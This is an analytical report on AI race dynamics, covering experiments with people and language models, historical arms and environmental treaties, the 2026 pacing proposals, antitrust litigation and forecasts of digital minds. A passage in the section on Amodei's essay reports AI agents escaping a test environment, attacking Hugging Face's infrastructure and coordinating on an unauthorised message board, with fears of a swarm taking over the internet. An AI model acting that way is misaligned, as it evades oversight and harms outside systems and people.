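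The 338 players in the main analysis made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk level and 56 percent of the time at each of the other two. The planned comparison, between the 60 and 90 percent risk levels, found no significant difference. Players' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their behavior in the race.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This correlation may not be causal, because each player's choices depend on everything that has happened in the race so far.

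Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, though the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned to test it. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the full analysis, but the effect wasn't statistically significant in the other. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that a lead instead made another one slightly more likely.

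If people tend to copy a careless rival, each additional company might set the others a bad example, though it might also set a good one. The experiment can't show which would matter more, because every race had two players.

### Language models with more rivals

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the same game and extends it to three, four and five companies. In the extended game, the companies share 4 units per round in proportion to their speed, and each safe company pays 1 unit for its precautions. The final prize stays at 100, however many companies compete.

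Each company therefore earns less when there are more companies, but safety costs it as much as before. The table shows the payoffs per round and how often two small OpenAI models chose unsafe development. The risk in the fourth column follows from the game's rules, assuming the race lasts nine rounds on average.

| Companies | Each earns if all are safe | Each earns if all are unsafe | Maximum risk above which all do better by being safe | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
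|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 13% | No matched races | No matched races |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 26% | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 33% | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. They don't attribute the differences to group size alone, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed.

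The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the number of companies. Pham and colleagues varied whether the prompt described the company's executive as cautious or risk-seeking. Across the seven models tested this way, the rate of unsafe choices was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-seeking description than with the most cautious one. Changing the number of companies changed that rate by at most 11 points.

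Falling behind had no consistent effect either. When given no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when in last place. With a risk-seeking executive, the leaders were less careful. Pham and colleagues suggest this could be because companies that often choose unsafe development are more likely to take the lead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

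The models are poor substitutes for people in this game. In the first five rounds of two-company races, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but the rival's last move, which best predicted people's choices, did little to predict the model's. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people responded only weakly to the risk.

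A model may also make plausible moves in the race without understanding it. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 17 percent of those that asked for an expected payoff. Stronger models probably do better.

These results can't replace a human experiment with three or more companies. They may be more relevant to AI agents that make decisions for companies, but only if those agents use similar models and prompts.

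### Students, small stakes and real companies

The students in the effort game could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. The players in the AI race earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. A company developing AI may have billions of dollars at stake, but larger stakes wouldn't necessarily make players more careful, because they would raise both the gain from winning and the loss from failing.

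Who suffers the loss may matter more. In the experimental race, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas a serious AI accident could also hurt rivals and the public. Judging by the race models, people could be even less careful if the losers suffer too.

Companies also make decisions differently from people in a laboratory. Each player in the AI race experiment had two minutes per round and could not bargain with the rival. A company can spend months on a decision, consult lawyers, sign contracts and let auditors in. Waichman and colleagues did not find the effect among managers, which is another reason for caution, although managers may behave differently or the experiment may have had too few of them to detect it.

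I trust the direction of these results more than the exact numbers. Students who had dropped to the lowest effort in a large group climbed to the highest with a fixed partner. The payoffs were the same in both settings, so small stakes can't easily explain the change. But the finding that collusion fades as the number of firms rises from two to four could easily change if the firms could talk to each other, or if one were much larger than the rest.

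### War games with two states

War games can include negotiation, espionage and military threats, which simple laboratory games leave out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams compete to develop advanced AI. Two play the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its actions before knowing the others' choices, and it can keep some of its actions secret.

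The teams usually split into two blocs along national lines, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. This often reduced four actors to roughly two, but agreement was still difficult. Many races led the two states to negotiate near the end of the game, but they usually couldn't find terms that satisfied both. When they did sign a hasty agreement, one side often broke it, and some games ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and agreeing on strict verification.

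These outcomes fit the theoretical worry that two states may cooperate badly if each cares mainly about staying ahead of the other. But they don't test it, because the game always had two states. A version with three states might have produced the same late, failed talks if time pressure or secrecy caused them.

Many of the players knew the subject well. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. But someone playing a president doesn't have to answer to voters, generals and a legislature as a real one does, and players who expect a game about an AI race may be quicker to race.

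The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the games. Some outcomes also follow from the rules. For example, if several teams build the most advanced AI, each rolls dice to see whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if even one is unsafe. The danger of extra developers is therefore an assumption of the game.

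The designers tried adding other teams in early, less structured versions of the game. Teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern its developers had few actions available and tended not to change the outcome much. This suggests that even when many parties have an interest, the agreement of only a few may matter, though the game may have limited the other teams' influence by giving them so little to do.

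## What real agreements show, from arms control to the AI companies in 2026

Governments have sometimes made the kind of deal that players in the war games usually failed to reach, even with rivals they expected to fight. Agreements on battleships, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases involved very different numbers of parties, so they are useful to compare with the attempts in 2026 to slow AI development.

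### Five navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) if Britain and Japan also made large cuts. Three months later, the three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy.

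The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped nearly all building of capital ships for ten years. It also capped the fleets of the United States and Britain at 525,000 tons each, Japan's at 315,000, and those of France and Italy at 175,000 each. By these caps, the effective number of navies was 4.1. No sixth country could have undermined the deal at the time, because Germany had lost its fleet and Russia was still recovering from civil war.

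The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told each other when they started a ship and how large it would be, and their naval attachés watched for anything unreported. This was enough to count battleships, which take years to build in large shipyards, but not to check a ship's size. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. After the treaty expired, Japan built two battleships of about 64,000 tons behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated their size for years.

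The five powers largely kept to the limits on capital ships but competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruiser fleets in 1930, but France and Italy refused. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

The number of naval powers can't explain why the Washington Naval Treaty ended, since the same five had signed it. Having only five probably helped them agree in 1922, but so did a shortage of money and American codebreaking. The codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and told Secretary of State Hughes the smallest share Tokyo would accept. In return for accepting it, Japan got a promise that the United States and Britain would not fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers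 still saw a fleet three fifths the size of America's as a humiliation, and by 1934 they had more influence than the treaty's supporters. An agreement that fixes each country's rank gives the lower-ranked ones a reason to leave when they think they can do better.

### A few producers and every country

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s, a few large chemical companies made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production and use of CFCs. It could take effect with only 11 members if together they accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

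Only a few governments had to agree to limit CFCs at first, but that number would have grown because China and India, which used few CFCs in 1987, could have built factories to supply their own populations. They joined after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Members also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In Barrett's treaty model, a country that leaves benefits from the others' efforts without contributing, whereas the trade ban made it expensive to stay outside the protocol.

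Each member of the Montreal Protocol reports how much of the controlled chemicals it produces, imports and exports, and scientists check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, even though reported production was close to zero. A year later, another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The ozone layer changes slowly enough to survive six years of undetected cheating, but a secret AI project could overtake everyone else in far less time.

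The Montreal Protocol has eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. In 2022, its scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The small number of producers made this easier, but the economics were also unusually good. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country cut them, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. Companies could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost, and DuPont expected to sell them.

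### Many emitters, but not that many

Climate treaties have had much less success. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for most industrialised countries and none for China or India. The United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a deeper cut in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by leaving or by refusing a new target.

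Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country chooses its own target. Members must report their emissions, and experts review the reports, but nobody can punish a country for missing its target or choosing an easy one. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The world now emits over 60 percent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990, although it would probably emit even more without climate policy.

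Carbon dioxide emissions are fairly concentrated, which complicates the apparent lesson that small groups succeed and large ones fail. The Global Carbon Project put China's share of fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 at 32 percent, the United States' at 13, India's at 8 and the European Union's at 7. The effective number of emitters is therefore between 7 and 8, and an agreement between China, the United States and India alone would cover more than half of these emissions.

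Those three have never made such an agreement, but cost probably explains this better than the number of actors does. CFCs were a small part of the economy, while fossil fuels still power most of it, and clean energy was more expensive for most of the period.

Slowing AI would involve a small number of parties, as the naval treaty did, but it would be expensive, as slowing climate change is. AI companies expect to get very rich from better models, whereas hardly anyone in 1987 expected to get rich from CFCs in the next decade.

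### From an open letter to a call to slow down

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the first large request that year to prepare for a slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, and made no requests of the companies.

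CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories of the employees' open letter. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down, which helps explain how so many employees of rival companies could sign the same letter.

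In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest first deciding at what point automated AI research would become severely dangerous. If companies reached that point, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would give companies something else to sell, as CFC substitutes did for DuPont. They also want technology that lets parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. They aren't certain that pacing AI development would do more good than harm.

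By September, Amodei had decided that preparation wasn't enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that summer. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from a test environment in July. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

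Amodei proposed three steps, which need the consent of more and more parties:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

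Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support on the same day. With Amodei, they ran four of the five largest American developers. If a small number of actors were enough for an agreement, this was a promising start.

But they didn't all support the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Holding back a model might prevent customers from misusing it, but the company could still use it to build the next one, which was Amodei's first concern.

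### How an agreement comes to look like a cartel

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, is a proposed class action for paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

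The small number of companies makes this accusation more plausible. Economists expect cartels where there are few firms, for the same reasons they expect a safety agreement to be easier to keep among few firms. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800 out of 10,000, which is true of a market of equal-sized firms if there are five or fewer. The five leading American developers would score about 2,200 if a court treated their shares of computing power as market shares.

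Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

The legal test the court chose would probably decide the case. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that if the agreement had no other purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful. They say companies that promise to slow down together face much more legal risk than companies that fund safety research together and each set their own timetable.

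A 1978 Supreme Court case shows how hard it is to defend an agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court ruled that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. The plaintiffs in the AI case make much the same point. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

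Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The three companies coordinated easily enough, and their agreement kept the air dirtier than it needed to be.

The plaintiffs also have to prove that there was an agreement. American law generally lets companies copy each other's behaviour if each decides for itself, so Anthropic could slow down in the hope that OpenAI would follow. Four executives who publicly support the same essay may only be stating similar opinions. But in the market experiments, groups of three or more firms rarely held back when they couldn't talk. Three developers are therefore less likely to succeed with the unspoken coordination the law allows than with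 an agreement, which could expose them to lawsuits.

The court doesn't seem to have decided any of this yet. On October 27, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and go to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had since refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI.

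### Safe harbours and waivers

Existing exceptions to antitrust law would cover parts of a pacing agreement. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. This would help developers who wanted to share the cost of safety research, but a promise to do less research would be hard to describe as a joint research venture. Holland & Knight call the protection partial and suggest that companies involve the government and perhaps ask Congress for a new safe harbour.

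Another possibility is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has organised for national defence. But a president who opposes slowing AI development is unlikely to organise one.

Companies may also ask the government to regulate them all. The Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying, even when the lobbyists want a law that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs in the AI case say they object only to a private deal, not to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

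In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies or at least to grant a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but didn't think companies needed to wait for a law or an exemption. He is probably right about audits and shared testing methods. A limit on speed is legally riskier, and an agency's promise not to sue would not stop customers from suing. Protection from private lawsuits would probably need an act of Congress.

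Some antitrust advocates don't want Congress to grant the exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The diesel case supports their suspicion, since an exemption for "safety" could cover talks that mostly protect profits. An exemption might be safer if officials attended the talks, published the results and had to approve any limit, but then it would depend on the officials as well as the companies.

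### An accord that leaves the pace alone

On September 29, 17 days after Amodei's essay, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which include all five leading American developers. Fifty companies would be unlikely to agree on a text that quickly.

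The accord is short and asks each company for four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and has problems fixed
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

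The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may advance, so in Gan's race model the companies race as fast as before. The lack of a speed limit also lowers the legal risk, because companies that adopt similar audits but set their own timetables are close to the kind of cooperation that Holland & Knight consider easier to defend. Politics may matter more than law, since Trump had already rejected calls for a slowdown.

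Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Both could support the same text because it left open the question of speed. A small group can agree quickly when it leaves out the issues its members disagree about.

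The accord's third layer also depends on how much the auditors can see. Naval attachés could see a shipyard from outside, while AI auditors need the company's permission to look. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside evaluators in, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given them an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

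### Paris in November

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

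The Paris Call had 16 signatories, more than three times as many as the naval treaty, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The US and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all the developers at or near the frontier. Shared alerts can still help the members, but a limit on the speed of AI development would do little with the same membership.

Two broader efforts have barely begun. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

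### Asking Congress for a speed limit

On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned from companies to legislators and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that under the proposal, the government could block models that failed safety tests, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one.

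The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a model while older models continue to help with research. Anthropic already makes its new models wait 14 days, except for safety work. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one company waited 90 days, it could lose much of its lead, but a law would make its American rivals wait too.

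A law also avoids the cartel problem, because companies that obey a government order haven't made a private agreement. But passing one requires a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who will sign it, rather than the agreement of a few chief executives. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger rules, so developers might have to satisfy as many as 50 state governments as well as the federal one.

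In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* counted three major proposals in Congress, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei feared that a swarm might be able to take over the internet sooner than that, within 6 to 12 months.

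Others want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Four of these companies are also being sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

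### The companies that are behind

Smaller developers worry that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal trade commissioner, expects smaller rivals would have to sell to the leaders or close.

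A freeze would fix everyone's rank, much as the naval treaty fixed Japan's. But Amodei opposes a full pause and proposes to slow the frontier, which could narrow the gap. If the leaders move at half speed and Bellamy's institute continues at full speed, the institute will catch up in a year. The objection is strongest against rules that impose the same fixed costs on everybody, since a large company can afford more lawyers and auditors. Fist and colleagues try to answer this objection by targeting only research that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and by rejecting regulation likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

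Letting followers catch up creates another problem, because each one that reaches the frontier is another developer that has to agree. Suppose the leaders are L months ahead and slow to a fraction v of full speed, while everyone else continues as before. The followers catch up after

L / (1 − v)

months. By then, the leaders have reached a point that they would otherwise have reached L months earlier. With a lead of six months, half speed lasts for 12 months before the followers catch up, and three-quarter speed lasts for 24, but either way the slowdown has bought six months. Whatever speed they choose, the leaders can delay a given level of AI only by as long as their lead, unless they slow the followers or bring them into the agreement.

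This estimate assumes that followers don't depend on the leaders, but some of them learn from the leaders' published methods or train on their models' output, and those followers would slow down too. On the other hand, a follower might attract money and staff from leaders whose growth had slowed.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, also accuses Amodei of ignoring the regulator. An official who could stop a model would have great power over the industry, and large companies could help write the rules. Amodei answers those who prefer voluntary action by saying that nobody should fully trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. That doesn't explain why anyone should trust the regulator, though the proposal to leave courts and states free to act would at least keep one agency from deciding alone.

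### China

Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so American developers could gain up to about a year by slowing down together. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. The remaining time would have to come from a longer lead or from China's agreement.

Trump objected that only China would be happy about a slowdown. In reply, Amodei proposes keeping the American lead large by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft, and preventing rivals from training on the models' output without permission. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these measures alongside the three-step plan. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the United States has room to be more cautious.

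Measures that slow China also make it harder to ask for its cooperation. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The naval treaty also left Japan with a smaller share, but Japan got something in return. So far the American proposals mostly offer China a lower chance of disaster, which its government would value highly only if it thinks disaster is likely.

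Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments are confident that people can stay in control. The freeze would involve only two parties, the minimum for a treaty, but each would need to know that the other had stopped. Amodei accepts an agreement with China only if its verification is ironclad or it is so limited that cheating would not threaten the other side's survival.

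Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline the two governments would use to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline easily passes Amodei's second test, because a government that failed to report an incident would gain little military advantage. A speed limit fails the test without inspectors or chips whose computations can be verified, because a secret project could overtake the side that obeyed. Neither government has publicly accepted that kind of inspection.

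## Expert forecasts of how many digital minds there will be and who will make them

The main evidence about future digital minds is a survey of experts and one researcher's estimates of how many there could be, whereas the companies and governments that negotiated over AI in 2026 already exist and can be counted. Most of the experts expect the United States and China to make most of the early digital minds, but this forecast doesn't show where they will run or who will control them.

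### Sixty-seven experts and one assumption

Caviola and Saad ran their survey in February and March 2025. They recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The 67 participants included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Only two participants worked in industry.

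For the questions about production and growth, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate of the chance of any digital mind by then was only 40 percent. The assumption may have pushed the growth forecasts up, because digital minds are probably fairly easy to make if somebody manages to create one that soon.

### Two countries and several companies

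The table shows the forecast shares of digital minds ten years after the first one.

| Place or producer | Median share | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 43.4% |
| China | 30% | 30.5% |
| Europe, including the UK | 10% | 11.7% |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 14.9% |
| Companies | 65% | 59.1% |
| Governments | 15% | 20.9% |
| Universities | 5% | 8.5% |
| Open-source developers | 5% | 6.0% |
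| Others | 3% | 9.9% |

The mean regional shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent. If we scale them down to total 100 percent, their squares add up to 0.314, so the effective number of regions is 1/0.314, or about 3.2. This calculation treats Europe as one actor and the rest of the world as another. If both were instead made up of many tiny producers, their squared shares would add almost nothing, leaving 0.279 from the United States and China. The effective number would then be about 3.6, so splitting the smaller groups more finely hardly changes the result.

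Averaging the forecasts makes production look more spread out than participants expected, because they disagreed about which country would produce more. Of the 57 who answered, 34 gave the United States a larger share than China, 15 gave China the larger share and 8 gave them equal shares. If half of a group expected every digital mind to come from the United States and the other half expected them all to come from China, the average forecast would have an effective number of 2, even though everyone expected 1. This may partly explain why the figure of 3.2 is higher than today's effective number of countries hosting AI chips, which is just under 2.

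The producer shares alone don't determine the effective number, because "companies" is a category that could contain three firms or three hundred. The effective number would be about 8 if three equal companies made all the companies' digital minds, two governments split the governments' share and every other producer was tiny. With five equal companies, it would be about 12.

Some producers may not know that they are making digital minds. The median forecast was that only 37 percent of digital minds would be created deliberately, though one large group of participants expected almost none to be and another expected nearly all to be. According to *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance*, gross errors about which systems are digital minds are a risk for anyone trying to govern them. A company could sign an agreement to limit digital minds and then break it without realising.

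### Why production might spread

Several participants' comments suggest more producers, or more places of production, than the shares imply. Developers might move production to countries with cheaper labour or energy, even if the United States still led in research. They might also build at sea or in space, where they could find renewable energy, better cooling or fewer regulations. Moving to another country would give that country's government a say in production, whereas building at sea or in space could leave only the company and its home government to deal with.

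Copying could add far more producers. Once someone has made a digital mind, copying it may become the main way to make others, and both companies and users could do it. Digital minds might also copy themselves or design new ones. Several participants mentioned AI systems as producers, although Caviola and Saad hadn't asked about them.

Participants also gave reasons to expect concentration. Leading companies have tended to stay ahead, and in a fast takeoff a single company or country might make most of the digital minds before anyone else caught up. But if the first digital mind is easy to replicate, many others could soon start making them.

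### Where digital minds are made and where they run

Caviola and Saad defined the place of production as the place where a system first qualifies as a digital mind. The system may later run somewhere else, controlled by people in a third place. For example, a Californian company might train a model in Indiana, where it becomes conscious, and then run a million copies in Brazil for customers in Japan. Indiana would be the place of production, but Brazilian law would apply to the data centres where the copies run.

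It isn't clear whether those million copies would count as American or Brazilian. Caviola and Saad decided not to specify what makes one digital mind distinct from another, partly because they struggled to find a suitable criterion. They thought most answers wouldn't depend much on the criterion. Answers about location might, because one participant could count a copy in the country where the original was trained and another in the country where the copy was started.

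If the United States and China each ran half of the digital minds they produced, and all other digital minds ran in many small countries, the effective number of host countries could be as high as 14, compared with at most 3.6 for producing countries. Two governments could still limit most production, but a rule about how to treat digital minds would need support in many more countries.

Control could remain concentrated even if the copies were widely distributed. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret and rents out access can switch off every copy, wherever the customers are. If the company publishes the parameters, it can't recall them, and each person who runs a copy decides how to treat that copy.

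### How quickly they might multiply

Participants also forecast how many years after the first digital mind such minds would match various numbers of humans in collective welfare capacity, meaning their capacity to benefit or suffer harm in a way that matters morally. The median forecasts were one year to match a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

These figures measure total welfare capacity, not the number of digital minds. A billion humans' worth of welfare capacity could belong to a billion digital minds with the capacity of one person each, or to a million with a thousand times that capacity. Most participants doubted that minds with such large capacities would matter much within ten years. But the survey left out systems with much less welfare capacity than a human, and one participant expected these simpler minds to outnumber people quickly.

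The main reason to expect rapid growth is that a developer with enough chips to train a digital mind would probably have enough to run many copies. Participants disagreed about how much this would matter. Excluding those who said digital minds would never match a billion humans, the mean forecast for reaching that point was 89 years, because a few people expected very slow growth.

Five years would leave little time for a treaty. One reason participants gave for expecting rapid growth was that preventing it would probably take stronger coordination than the world could arrange in time. If so, having just two main producing countries would help only if those countries had started talking before the first digital mind appeared.

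### Two ways to estimate the number

Shiller estimated numbers of individuals, using the definition based on outward traits instead of experience, and scored each of the five traits from 1 to 3. A system's "mindedness" is its squared total score divided by 225, the square of the highest possible total. A virtual friend that scores 14 out of 15 has a mindedness of 0.87, while a robot labourer that scores 7 has 0.22.

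Shiller's first method is based on what people might want digital minds for, such as virtual friends, AI employees or characters in simulated worlds. For each use, Shiller estimated when a workable product would appear, how many people might want it and how quickly they would adopt it. Shiller then added up the uses to get a total for each year.

The second method starts from the supply of chips:

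number of minds = (total computing power × share used for digital minds) / computing power per mind

In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform 3.25 × 10²⁵ operations per second by 2050. If 0.01 percent of that capacity goes to digital minds and each needs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second, about as many as the small language model Llama-2 7B needs, the chips could run 2.3 billion digital minds at once.

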